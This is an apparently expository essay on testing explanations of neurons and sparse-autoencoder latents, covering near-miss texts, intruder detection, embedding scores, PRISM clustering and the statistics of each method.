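In one experiment, language models had to summarize a subtopic that was related to the documents' general theme but that none of the documents discussed. The models were instructed to answer "No insights found" if nothing was relevant, so this was the right answer in all 250 cases. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave it in only 21% of cases on conversations. GPT-4o wrote a summary about 44% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B did best, but gave the right answer only 71% of the time. The models were also more likely to write an unwarranted summary when they had more documents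 to read. This is worrying for neuron explanations because explainers often read twenty or more excerpts at once.

In another experiment, the models had to report only the points that at least two of the documents shared, which is closer to an explainer's task. Their summaries became shorter, so the instruction had some effect. But the share of their content that was wrong was about 10 percentage points higher for news and 4 points higher for conversations than when they could report any point on the subtopic.

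Belem and colleagues then read more than 700 points from summaries of two documents. When the task was to report shared points from news articles, over 70% of each model's errors involved not following the instructions. At least 80% of these failures were points that the documents did not share. Fabrication was rare. A typical error presented a true statement about one document as something both had in common, much as "baking" accurately describes only some of the ten excerpts.

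Other errors resemble the remaining summaries in the table. Many points were so generic that they added nothing, and some only paraphrased the subtopic. Some turned one person's opinion into a general claim. Others narrowed the subject, for example by mentioning only a bank when the document covered both banks and government agencies.

These results do not carry over directly to neurons. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at declining, but the results do cover GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which have both served as explainers in published work on neurons and latents. The documents were also designed to contain no contradictions, and Belem and colleagues left contradictory documents to future work, so their experiments provide no evidence about how models summarise sources that disagree.

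The task also differed in that a subtopic is either in the documents or not, so "No insights found" has a clear meaning. Any set of excerpts has some features in common, so to answer "No common pattern", an explainer has to judge that those features are too widespread or too incidental to count. This seems harder than noticing that a subtopic is missing.

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on neuron explanations. Kopf and colleagues came close. They had Gemini describe groups of random sentences as a control, but they reported how well the descriptions scored, not how often Gemini declined to write one. At another stage, they asked Gemini to name groups of finished descriptions and entered "N/A" for groups that received no concise label.

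The missing experiment would take little work. A researcher could take ten excerpts from the top examples of ten different units, allow "no common pattern" as an answer, and count how often the explainer chose it. The researcher would also need sets that people had judged coherent, to check whether the explainer gives that answer too often. For example, "no common pattern" would have been a reasonable answer for the base64 latent, but it would have been wrong because the strings all decoded to ordinary text.

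### Examples with opposite meanings

Contradictory examples need to be treated separately from unrelated ones, because opposites are usually closely related. Suppose a unit's examples include "scalding soup" and "an ice-cold beer", and the explanation is "temperature". The examples contradict each other, but the set may still be coherent because both are about temperature, which most text does not mention.

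If the examples are "don't stop now" and "the rain won't stop", the explanation "requests to stop" contains the right word but reverses the meaning, since both excerpts are about carrying on. Bills and colleagues mention a real "don't stop" neuron in their credits, and EleutherAI discusses a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". EleutherAI points out that "the word 'stop'" would be too broad an explanation for this latent, and "'stop' after 'don't'" would be too narrow.

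More top-activating examples will not show which explanation is right, because the unit is active on all of them. The researcher needs to test near misses, which are texts that resemble the examples but differ in one respect, and see which ones do not activate the unit. For "stop", four short texts are enough to distinguish three hypotheses.

| Text | If the unit responds to any "stop" | If it responds to "stop" after a negation | If it responds to the idea of carrying on |
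|---|---|---|---|
| Don't stop now | Active | Active | Active |
| Please stop now | Active | Silent | Silent |
| Please keep going | Silent | Silent | Active |
| Don't start now | Silent | Silent | Silent |

A unit summarized as "requests to stop" might be active on "don't stop now". If it is also active on "please stop now", the two opposite requests share a broader concept, which is any mention of stopping. If it is inactive on "please stop now", the summary wrongly describes the request as one to stop. "Please keep going" then shows whether the unit depends on the words or their meaning, and "don't start now" tests whether it is simply responding to "don't".

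The same approach works for temperature. The researcher tries "lukewarm tea" and "the thermometer read 18 degrees", which concern temperature but not heat or cold, and "a deafening noise", which is extreme but not a temperature. If the unit responds to the first two but not to the noise, "temperature" is a good explanation. If it responds only to the noise, the concept is more likely to be extremes of any kind.

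The unit might also respond to hot and cold things and to none of the three near misses. It could then be described as responding to one concept, extreme temperature, or to two concepts that happen to be opposites. Both descriptions fit exactly the same texts, so no further test on text can distinguish them, and choosing between them requires a judgement about what counts as one concept.

Ordinary scoring is bad at catching explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI notes that a simulator given only the explanation "the word 'stop'" could mark every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation, because the scoring texts come largely from the unit's own activating examples, where nearly every "stop" follows "don't" or "won't". Adding random text hardly helps, since most random excerpts do not contain "stop". Near misses directly test whether the unit stays inactive on texts that do not fit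 the explanation, as the strict reading in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* requires.

In a near miss, the words that change the meaning have to come first, because in the models researchers usually study, a unit's activation on a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. "Don't stop" is a fair test, but "stop? Never!" is not, because the unit has already responded to "stop" by the time "never" appears. The researcher also has to decide when a unit counts as inactive. A latent is exactly zero on most tokens, but GPT-2's neurons rarely are, because the model uses a smoother function than the one that replaces negative values with zero. For these neurons, the researcher needs a threshold, such as the neuron's usual activation on random text.

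Language models can supply some of the texts, but EleutherAI found them unreliable at writing negations or passages that almost contain a concept. It suggests replacing the activating tokens with synonyms that do not activate the unit, or borrowing excerpts from latents with similar directions. OpenAI had some success with GPT-4, which raised the scores by proposing possible counterexamples and revising its explanations after seeing how the neuron responded to them. The two findings are compatible because a badly written counterexample does little harm if the researcher runs the network on it to check whether it activates the unit. It does more harm if the researcher simply assumes that a text the model intended as a near miss does not activate the unit.

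### Neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL

The best-documented example of a suspected mixture behind a single label is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI released its explanations along with lists of interesting neurons that had "preliminary descriptions". One list is titled "Neurons that score high on random, possibly monosemantic?", according to a copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Kopf and colleagues write that OpenAI had labelled neuron 3815 as possibly monosemantic, but they drop the "possibly" in the caption to their main figure, which makes OpenAI's claim sound firmer than it was.

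Kopf and colleagues sorted the neuron's high-activation excerpts into groups of similar texts and had Gemini describe each group. The figure gives three of the descriptions:

- quantities, specifically numbers and time periods
- personal experiences or opinions
- indefinite articles before contextual nouns

These sound like three unrelated concepts, one about amounts, one about subject matter and one about grammar. Kopf and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to multiple distinct concepts.

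The method of Kopf and colleagues always forms five groups, so the number of groups is not evidence that a neuron responds to unrelated things. A neuron that responded only to pets would also get five groups, perhaps for dogs, cats, fish, birds and vets. Kopf and colleagues chose a fixed number as a compromise between readability and coverage. The evidence is in how much the groups' descriptions differ. They argue that if the groups are alike, the descriptions will be alike too, and their measure of polysemanticity will be low.

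But different descriptions can also come from a single concept. If the groups differ in topic, Gemini may describe the topics and overlook what the neuron responds to in all of them. This could be true of the three descriptions of neuron 3815. English expresses many quantities and periods with an indefinite article, as in "a few", "a dozen" and "a week", and people describing their experiences often write "I had a great time" or "it was a mistake". The neuron might respond to "a" and "an" in certain positions, which would make the first two descriptions incidental, but this is only a guess. The groups may also contain different texts from the ones OpenAI's researchers looked at, because Kopf and colleagues ranked passages of up to 512 tokens by their average activation. A passage can have a high average without containing any of the neuron's strongest activations.

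Testing neuron 3815 on phrases that fit only one of its three descriptions could show whether they describe one concept. "Seven weeks" is a quantity without an article, "I loved it" is a personal experience without one, and "a window" has an article but is neither a measured amount nor an experience. If the neuron is active on "a window" but not on the other two, the three descriptions are probably one concept seen in three settings. If it is active on all three phrases, OpenAI's question mark was justified, and any one-phrase summary of the neuron would hide a mixture.

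## Testing the examples without an explanation by finding the intruder

Gemini's three descriptions of neuron 3815 may refer to one concept or to three, and a fourth description would do little to settle which. Researchers can instead test the examples directly, without explanations. In a test called intruder detection, they mix several excerpts that activate the neuron with one that does not, and ask a judge to pick the one that doesn't belong. If the activating excerpts share a concept, the judge should find this easy.

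### From lists of words to excerpts

The idea of finding an intruder comes from work on topic models, statistical methods for finding themes in a large collection of documents. Each topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. Researchers usually look only at the most probable words, such as "play", "film", "movie" and "theater", and give the list a title. Morstatter and Liu (2018), in *In Search of Coherence and Consensus*, call this practice "eyeballing" and suggest that people may be able to find some meaning in any group of words. People who explain neurons have much the same problem.

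*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) proposed a test in which people see a topic's five most probable words plus an intruder, and pick the word that does not belong. The intruder had to be improbable in that topic, so that it would not fit by accident, and probable in some other topic, so that people could not spot it just because it was rare. Most people quickly find the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow" but have to guess in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire".

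Eight paid workers judged each set, and a topic's score was the share of them who found the intruder. One topic from *New York Times* articles had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis", which was a real topic word, so the topic scored badly, and the wrong answers made it clear which word was responsible. Chang and colleagues also found that the topic models that best predicted the words of new documents tended to have less coherent topics, so predictive scores could not replace a test of the topics themselves.

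A simpler method is to have people rate each topic, usually on a three-point scale. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) contrasts such ratings with intrusion, which it describes as a behavioural test. Ratings are opinions that a plausible title can influence, whereas each intrusion trial has a right answer.

Researchers later applied the test to word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and then to whole texts. In *Analyzing Polarization in Social Media* (2019), a study of tweets about mass shootings, judges saw three tweets typical of one topic and one typical of another. Paulo and Belrose's 2025 version for SAE latents works similarly.

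### The procedure for a latent

One trial of Paulo and Belrose's test has four steps:

1. Choose one decile of the latent's activations at random, and draw four excerpts of 32 tokens from it.
2. Draw an intruder, which is an excerpt that activates other latents but not this one.
3. Highlight the tokens that activate the latent in the four excerpts. Highlight randomly chosen tokens in the intruder, about as many as the other excerpts have on average.
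4. Shuffle the five excerpts and ask the judge for the number of the intruder.

For the invented pet neuron, a trial might look like this:

> 1. who feeds your <<hamster>> when you travel?
> 2. our old <<terrier>> hates the postman
> 3. the committee approved <<the>> budget
> 4. a <<kitten>> asleep in the laundry basket
> 5. the vet said the <<puppy>> would walk again

The judge should answer 3. A judge who guesses is right 20% of the time. The latent's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the deciles.

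Paulo and Belrose show whole excerpts because many latents activate on several tokens in a passage, often adjacent ones, and a list of single words would not show this. In the original test, Chang and colleagues told their workers to attend to the meanings of words and ignore grammar and spelling. That instruction makes sense for topics, but it should change for neurons, because a judge who followed it would fail on units like the Llama neuron that responds to "stab", "LAB" and "CAB".

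### How people and language models performed

Paulo and Belrose tested 56 latents from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small open language model. Human judges found the intruder in 65% of trials, and in 78% when the excerpts came from the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. The judges were given no explanations of the latents, so a few other examples were often enough for them to recognise what belonged.

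The human judges were Paulo and Belrose, who had designed the test. They knew how the trials worked, including that the intruder's highlights were random. They also saw between 10 and 20 trials for a typical latent, so they could learn its pattern as they went. They mixed the latents to reduce this effect, but people who had not designed the test might still score lower.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the same latents, with at least 50 trials for each. The Spearman correlation between its scores and the human scores, which compares how the two rank the latents, was 0.85. The ordinary (Pearson) correlations for all five models were:

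| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |

The four larger models agreed with one another slightly better than with the humans, at 0.85 to 0.91. This may be partly because the human scores come from fewer trials and are noisier. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's.

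Claude usually scored lower than the humans. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that Claude does not rely on convoluted patterns that people cannot see. But the humans' familiarity with the test could also explain some of the gap.

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, found the intruder in only 27% of trials, which would make these latents look almost meaningless. A low score can therefore reflect a weak judge. It can also reflect a badly designed prompt. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied the test to Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures from chains of amino acids. On 20 latents that they already knew to respond to particular amino acids, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an accuracy of only 0.17 when the prompt allowed it 16 tokens for its answer. With 512 tokens, its accuracy was 0.97.

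Higher intruder scores were loosely associated with better explanations. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, human intruder scores had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores, both of which depend on a written explanation. One would expect this if coherence and predictive accuracy are related but different.

### How many trials a latent needs

One correct answer means little when a guess succeeds one time in five. If a judge guesses on every one of *n* trials, the probability of at least *m* correct answers is

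*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from *m* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are correct.

Jedryszek and Crook counted a latent as interpretable if the judge's accuracy was at least 0.5. They ran 24 to 54 trials per latent, with a median of 42. The formula shows why the number of trials matters.

| Trials | Correct answers needed | Probability of reaching 0.5 by guessing |
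|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3.3% |
| 24 | 12 | 0.1% |
| 42 | 21 | 0.001% |

Jedryszek and Crook tested 141 latents. If all of them had been meaningless, four or five would still have appeared to succeed by chance with ten trials each. With 24 trials each, the expected number is about 0.14.

An accuracy below 0.5 can still be better than guessing. The judge did better than chance on 61 of the 141 latents, by the usual standard that guessing would do as well less than 5% of the time. Its accuracy reached 0.5 on only 17 of these. On the other 44, it did better than guessing but was still wrong more than half of the time.

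Twenty-four trials also give only a rough estimate of a latent's score. If the true accuracy is 75%, the measured accuracy will usually be between 58% and 92%. Halving this range takes four times as many trials. The human scores for individual latents in Paulo and Belrose's experiment are rougher still, although their average over 56 latents is more reliable.

The judge may also pick some positions in the list more often than others. In Jedryszek and Crook's trials, its accuracy rose from 0.28 when the intruder came first to 0.40 when it came last. Shuffling the list prevents this bias from favouring particular latents, but the bias still adds noise.

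### A cheaper test with embeddings

Intruder detection needs a capable language model for every trial. Paulo and Belrose also tried example embedding scoring, which needs much less computation because it uses a model with only 22 million parameters. The model converts each excerpt into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar content get embeddings that are close together. The test measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

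Each round uses a set of activating excerpts *E*₊ and a set of non-activating excerpts *E*₋. It also uses two further excerpts as queries: *q*₊, which activates the latent, and *q*₋, which does not. The test then calculates how much closer each query is to its own set than to the other one:

Δ₊ = mean cos(*q*₊, *E*₊) − mean cos(*q*₊, *E*₋)

Δ₋ = mean cos(*q*₋, *E*₋) − mean cos(*q*₋, *E*₊)

If a new excerpt about a rabbit has an average cosine similarity of 0.5 with the other pet excerpts and 0.1 with the non-activating ones, then Δ₊ is 0.4, and the new excerpt belongs with the pet excerpts.

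Paulo and Belrose combine many such results into an AUROC, which is the probability that a random activating query scores higher than a random non-activating one. A natural score for a query is how much closer it is to the activating set than to the non-activating set. This is Δ₊ for an activating query and −Δ₋ for a non-activating one. An AUROC of 1 means the scores separate the two kinds of query perfectly, and 0.5 is chance.

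The embedding scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human intruder scores. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the embedding, which describes an excerpt as a whole and is not very sensitive to the token that activates the latent. The embedding model has probably also never learned what the highlighting marks mean. If a latent activates on the word "to" in passages about banks, birds and hospitals, a person would see the pattern in the highlights immediately, but the embeddings would be far apart. A low score is therefore weak evidence of incoherence. The test is more useful for quickly finding latents whose examples share a subject.

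### Why a unit with two concepts can score 75%

An intruder only has to fit less well than the other excerpts, which need not all share a concept. Suppose an ideal judge groups the five excerpts by concept and picks at random among those that match no other. Suppose also that the unit responds equally often to two unrelated concepts, chess and soup, and that the intruder concerns neither. The four activating excerpts can split between the two concepts in three ways.

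| Activating excerpts | Probability | Excerpts left alone | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All about one concept | 1/8 | The intruder | 1 |
| Three about one, one about the other | 1/2 | The intruder and one activating excerpt | 1/2 |
| Two about each | 3/8 | The intruder | 1 |

The expected score is

1/8 + (1/2)(1/2) + 3/8 = 3/4.

So a unit that responds equally often to two concepts scores 75%, which is higher than the average human score on the SmolLM2 latents. The same reasoning gives 56% for three equally common concepts, 46% for four, 40% for five and 29% for ten. These figures are illustrative, since real judges make mistakes and real concepts overlap, but they show that a unit can score well above 20% even when it responds to several concepts.

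The ten excerpts about baking, tennis and renting would also pass Jedryszek and Crook's threshold of 0.5. If each trial used four of them, chosen at random, the ideal judge would find the intruder 54% of the time.

Making one of the two concepts more common than the other only raises the score. If 90% of the excerpts are about chess and 10% about soup, the ideal judge scores 85%, because in most trials all the activating excerpts are about chess. Adding excerpts to each trial makes the problem worse. With nine activating excerpts and two equally common concepts, a trial rarely has only one excerpt about either concept, so the ideal judge scores 98%.

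A score of 75% could therefore mean that the unit has two concepts and the judge is perfect, or that the unit has one concept and the judge sees the pattern in 69% of trials and guesses in the rest. With few trials, even a score above 80% does not rule out an equal mixture of two concepts. If the true score is 75%, the judge will get 13 or more of 15 trials right about a quarter of the time.

A unit that responds to unrelated things can score 100%, because all four activating excerpts in a trial come from the same decile of activation strength. Suppose a unit activates strongly on pets and weakly on kitchen furniture. The activating excerpts in each trial will be all pets or all furniture, so the intruder will always stand out. To check whether what a latent responds to changes with activation strength, Paulo and Belrose also drew intruders from other deciles of the same latent.

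Example embedding scoring is no better at exposing mixtures. If half of the activating set is about chess and half about soup, a chess query is close to only half of the set, so Δ₊ is about half as large as it would be for a unit that responds only to chess. But Δ₊ would still be positive, and without noise the AUROC would still be 1, even with five concepts.

### Questions that would reveal a mixture

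In work on topic models, Morstatter and Liu (2016), in *A Novel Measure for Coherence in Statistical Topic Models*, point out that a successful intrusion test shows that the intruder is far from the topic's words, but not that those words are close to one another. They therefore asked people to pick two intruders even though there was only one. People's second choices converge on a topic word that fits badly, but scatter if the topic words belong together, because there is no good second choice. They measured this scatter with entropy, which is high when the answers are evenly spread.

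The new measure was tested on 185 topics from Wikipedia. Everybody found the intruder "shipping" among "canada", "canadian", "north", "ontario" and "http", so this topic had a perfect score on the original test. It scored 0.20 on the new measure, where 1 is best, presumably because people also chose "http". The topic "film", "series", "show", "television" and "films" scored 1.00 on the new measure. Across all the topics, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.09.

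This shows that the original test misses something, but it is less clear that the new measure captures coherence. The words in a coherent topic should often occur together, so the new measure should correlate positively with standard measures of co-occurrence. Its correlations with two of them were negative, at −0.44 and −0.58.

The method would also miss many mixtures of two concepts. If three excerpts are about chess and one is about soup, the soup excerpt is an obvious second choice. But if two are about each, no single excerpt stands out, and the second choices scatter as they do for a coherent set. This even split occurs in three trials out of eight when the two concepts are equally common.

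A more direct approach is to ask judges how many concepts a set contains. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) did this for topics by showing judges eight words and asking whether they came from one topic or two. Half of the sets contained a topic's top eight words. The others combined the top four words from each of two topics, which were chosen to be as similar as possible. Some words in every set were in bold, so the judges only had to decide whether the bold and plain words belonged together. The bold words were one topic's words in the mixed sets and random words in the others.

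Prouteau and colleagues mixed topics deliberately because they wanted to know whether a model's topics were distinct from one another. With a neuron, the researcher doesn't know whether the excerpts are mixed, but sets whose makeup is known could show how reliable the judge is. The researcher could first show the judge eight excerpts from one well-understood unit, or four from each of two such units, ask whether they contain one concept or two, and count the errors. The researcher would then ask the same question about eight excerpts from the unit under study. If the judge answers "two" about as often as it does for the deliberate mixtures, the unit is probably mixed. The judge also needs to be told how broad a single concept can be, or it might divide excerpts about pets into dogs and rodents.

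A smaller change to the intruder test would also help. Suppose that each trial contains only two activating excerpts and one intruder. If the two share a concept, the ideal judge is always right. If they do not, all three excerpts are alone and the judge guesses. When *s* is the probability that two activating excerpts share a concept, the expected score is

*s* + (1 − *s*)/3 = 1/3 + 2*s*/3.

The researcher can calculate *s* from the score. A coherent unit scores 100%, which gives *s* = 1. A unit with two equally common concepts scores 67%, which gives *s* = 1/2, and one with five scores 47%, which gives *s* = 1/5. The disadvantage is that two excerpts give a real judge less evidence. A subtle pattern may be visible in four excerpts but not in two, and any two excerpts may share something by accident.

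Whichever version researchers use, they should also record which excerpts the judge wrongly chooses. If the judge repeatedly makes the mistake of choosing the minority excerpt in chess-and-soup trials, that is evidence of a mixture, much as "taxis" was for Chang and colleagues.

### When the highlights give the intruder away

The judge may also find the intruder from the highlights alone, which makes incoherent latents look coherent. In Paulo and Belrose's trials, the highlights in the activating excerpts mark the tokens on which the latent activates, while those in the intruder are random. Suppose a latent responds to chess, soup and Portuguese surnames, and the highlighted words are "kingside", "leeks", "Figueiredo", "bishop" and "of". These words share no single concept, but "of" is the obvious choice because it looks random. Scattered highlights will also reveal the intruder if the latent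 usually activates on several adjacent tokens.

Jedryszek and Crook measured the size of such a leak by calculating how often a simple rule would find the intruder using only the positions of the highlighted amino acids. When the intruder had as many highlights as the other excerpts, but in random positions, the rule's accuracy was 0.80. The activating excerpts were centred on the latent's strongest activation, so the rule only had to choose the excerpt with no highlight at its centre. Text excerpts do not have to be centred, so the leak in Paulo and Belrose's test may be smaller, but they did not report a check for it.

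To remove the cue, Jedryszek and Crook copied the pattern of highlights from another of the latent's own activating excerpts onto the intruder. The rule's accuracy fell to 0.204, almost exactly chance. A small cue remained because the number of highlights could still differ. The judge was right in 48% of trials where the intruder's count stood out and in 32% of the others. Jedryszek and Crook estimate that this cue added about 0.03 to the judge's overall accuracy.

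Copying positions would not fully solve the problem for text, because the highlights might still land on words like "of". A better option is to highlight the tokens on which another latent activates, using a latent that activates on a similar number of tokens. Paulo and Belrose already choose intruders that activate other latents, so such tokens are available. In the example above, the fifth word might then be "kitten", and the judge would have no reason to prefer it to "leeks".

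Even with fair highlights, a judge may succeed by noticing something much simpler than the concept in question. Jedryszek and Crook's judge had an overall accuracy of 0.34. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted did slightly better, at 0.36. In the 150 trials where the most common highlighted amino acid was the same in the intruder as in the other excerpts, the judge's accuracy was only 0.15, no better than guessing. Some latents responded to an amino acid only in specific contexts, such as where a protein binds zinc, but the test gave no evidence that the judge had recognised those contexts.

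Near misses also make useful intruders. For the latent that activates on "stop" after a negation, the judge can identify "please stop now", with "stop" highlighted, as the intruder only by noticing that it lacks a negation. The judge could spot an intruder about gardening without noticing this. The choice of intruder therefore sets the level of detail at which the test measures coherence, and researchers should choose intruders that fall just outside the level they have stated. Closer intruders will usually lower the scores, so two groups of units are comparable only if their intruders are equally difficult. In 2009, for example, Chang and colleagues suspected that one type of topic model had scored badly because some of its intruders came from topics closely related to the ones they were supposed to disrupt.

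## Counting the concepts by clustering the examples

An intruder score of 75% may mean that a unit responds to two unrelated concepts. To find out, a researcher can group similar texts among the unit's examples and check how much the groups differ. Kopf and colleagues automated this in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, which produced the three descriptions of neuron 3815. Their method, PRISM, gives each unit several explanations instead of one and scores how similar they are.

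### PRISM step by step

1. Run the model over C4, a large web corpus, in excerpts of 512 tokens, and average the unit's activation over each excerpt. From the top 1% of excerpts by this average, take 1,000, spaced evenly by rank.
2. Convert each excerpt into an embedding, and sort the embeddings into five groups with k-means. This algorithm places five provisional centres, assigns every excerpt to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its excerpts, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
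3. From each group, give Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation, with the most active tokens highlighted, and ask for a short explanation.
4. Embed the five explanations and average the cosine similarity over all ten pairs.

The first three steps take about nine minutes per unit on one GPU. At that rate, the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would take more than five years.

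Kopf and colleagues call the final average a polysemanticity score, but they are inconsistent about what a low score means. In their definition, it means that the unit is more polysemantic, while elsewhere they write that similar groups produce a low score. Below, "mean similarity" refers to this average. A high value suggests one concept, and a low value suggests several.

Suppose that two explanations of the same concept have a similarity of 0.8, and two explanations of unrelated concepts have a similarity of 0.2. For a unit that responds to pets, k-means might form groups about dogs, cats, fish, birds and vets. All ten pairs of explanations concern pets, so the mean similarity is 0.8. For a unit that responds to chess, soup and Portuguese surnames, it might form two groups about chess, two about soup and one about surnames. Only two of the ten pairs share a concept, so the mean is

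(2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.32.

The result also depends on how k-means divides the groups among the concepts.

| Concepts | Groups per concept | Pairs that share a concept | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 and 1 | 6 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3, 1 and 1 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 2, 2 and 1 | 2 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 1 each | 0 | 0.20 |

The mean determines the number of concepts in this example, but not with real explanations, because their similarities vary from pair to pair. A mean of 0.44 might come from two concepts, or from one concept that Gemini described in five rather different ways.

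### Similar explanations of different examples

The excerpts affect the mean similarity only through what Gemini writes about them. Suppose Gemini describes the chess excerpts as "specialised terms in a technical setting", the soup excerpts as "domain-specific vocabulary" and the surnames as "specific terms from a particular field". These phrases are so alike that the unit could score as high as the pet unit. A vaguer explainer therefore makes units look more monosemantic. Kopf and colleagues found that smaller language models wrote generic descriptions, so a researcher who replaced Gemini with a smaller model might see the mean similarity rise although the units had not changed.

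In an appendix, Kopf and colleagues checked the score by giving each unit five random explanations in place of its own. The mean similarity was usually much lower for the random explanations, as it should be. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the neurons' own explanations were often about as dissimilar as random ones. Kopf and colleagues conclude that Llama's neurons probably have more diverse explanations than the units of other models. The latents of Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, had the most similar explanations. But for both Llama's neurons and Gemma Scope's latents, the average explanation predicted activity no better than chance, so the similarity of the explanations is poor evidence of how polysemantic the units are.

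The check is also rather easy to pass. In the example above, random explanations would score about 0.2 and the unit for chess, soup and surnames would score 0.32, so even a badly mixed unit would score above the random baseline. A harder check would be to pool examples from two, three or four well-understood units, run PRISM on each pool, and see whether the mean similarity falls as the number of units rises.

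Kopf and colleagues also compared the score with one co-author's judgement of six units. The co-author read the five groups of excerpts for each unit and wrote an explanation for every group without seeing Gemini's, then rated each unit on an 11-point scale from polysemantic to monosemantic. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, the co-author and Gemini both mentioned US presidents and special occasions, but the co-author also wrote "separation" and "encryption" where Gemini wrote about recollection and personal experiences. For another unit, nearly all the explanations from both were about measuring time.

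The reported correlation between the ratings and the mean similarity is high, but six units are too few to establish this. Even if the measured correlation were 0.9, the true one could plausibly be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.99. The rater also worked with groups that k-means had already formed, so we can't tell from the comparison whether those groups were the right ones.

Comparing the excerpts themselves would be better. A researcher could adapt the test of Prouteau and colleagues by asking a judge, for each of the ten pairs of groups, whether the excerpts contain one concept or two. If the judge answers "one" for every pair, such as dogs and cats or dogs and fish, the five groups count as a single concept, whatever words Gemini used to describe them.

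### What to embed

The embedding model in PRISM embeds all 512 tokens of an excerpt without any information about where the unit was active, so k-means sorts the excerpts mainly by topic. Paulo and Belrose saw a similar weakness in their embedding test, even though their excerpts were only 32 tokens long.

Sorting by topic can cause two opposite mistakes. A unit that responds only to the word "to" looks polysemantic if Gemini describes the topic of each group and omits the word. Conversely, a unit that responds to two unrelated things in football reports, players' surnames and times such as "the 63rd minute", can look monosemantic. All the excerpts have the same topic, so k-means is unlikely to separate the surnames from the times, and Gemini may describe every group as "football reports".

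Kopf and colleagues highlight the tokens whose activation is in the top tenth for each excerpt, which can mean 51 tokens in a full-length excerpt. The highlights help Gemini somewhat, but over 20 excerpts it may still have to find the pattern in about 1,000 highlighted tokens.

One remedy is to embed only a short passage that ends at the most active token, since later text cannot affect the activation there. Another is to cluster the subject model's own activations at that token, which depend on the word and its context, instead of using an embedding model. These activations also carry information about grammar and position, so they may separate excerpts that a person would group together. One could test these choices by mixing examples from several well-understood units and checking which choice best sorts them back into the original units.

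### How many groups to allow

PRISM always forms five groups, so a unit with eight concepts must have at least two of them in the same group. Even a unit with two concepts may not get a separate group for each, because k-means tries to make the total squared distance between excerpts and their centres as small as possible. When it splits one group into parts of *n*₁ and *n*₂ excerpts, it reduces this total by

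*n*₁*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂) × *D*²,

where *D* is the distance between the centres of the two parts.

Suppose that 980 of the 1,000 excerpts are about chess and 20 contain Portuguese surnames. Splitting the chess excerpts into equal halves, openings and endgames, reduces the total squared distance to the group centers by 245 times the squared distance between the centers of those halves. Separating the surnames from chess reduces it by only 19.6 times the squared distance between their centers. K-means will therefore tend to split chess first unless the surnames are more than about 3.5 times as far from chess as openings are from endgames. With five groups, it could easily use all of them on chess.

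A researcher can instead try several numbers of groups and keep the number that fits best. Gupta and Kumar (2025) did this for ResNet-50, an image classifier, in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They took the 50 image patches that most activated each neuron (strictly, each channel, which applies the same detector across the whole image). They embedded the patches with CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space, then ran k-means with two to five groups.

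To choose the number, they used the silhouette score. For one patch, let *a* be its average distance from the others in its group, and *b* its average distance from the nearest other group. The score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

A patch with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8 scores 0.75, so it clearly belongs to its group. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.6, it scores only 0.17. Gupta and Kumar average this score over all 50 patches and keep the number of groups with the highest average, usually two or three. They never consider a single group, because *b* is undefined without a second one, so a coherent neuron can only be identified by a low score.

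Their index combines three measurements:

- the average silhouette score
- how closely the groups match the class labels of the images
- how clearly each group matches one phrase from a list of 1,602, measured by the gap between its best and second-best match

Any 50 points can be divided into groups that look slightly separate, so Gupta and Kumar compare each of their three measurements with its values on randomised data. They convert each difference to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is chance, and multiply the three numbers. A neuron at chance on all three measurements gets a score of 0.125, and a high score is supposed to mean that the neuron is polysemantic.

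A random baseline is a good idea, but the one they describe for the silhouette score cannot work. They randomise the patches by rotating all the embeddings together. As they note, rotation preserves distances, and the silhouette score depends only on distances. Every neuron should therefore score at chance, apart from variation in where k-means starts. Yet they report that this score alone perfectly separates real neurons in the network's last stage from randomised data, with an AUROC of 1.000. Something other than the described procedure must have produced that figure. A better baseline would be random points from a single cloud with the same overall spread as the real embeddings, since the question is whether the patches form more than one group.

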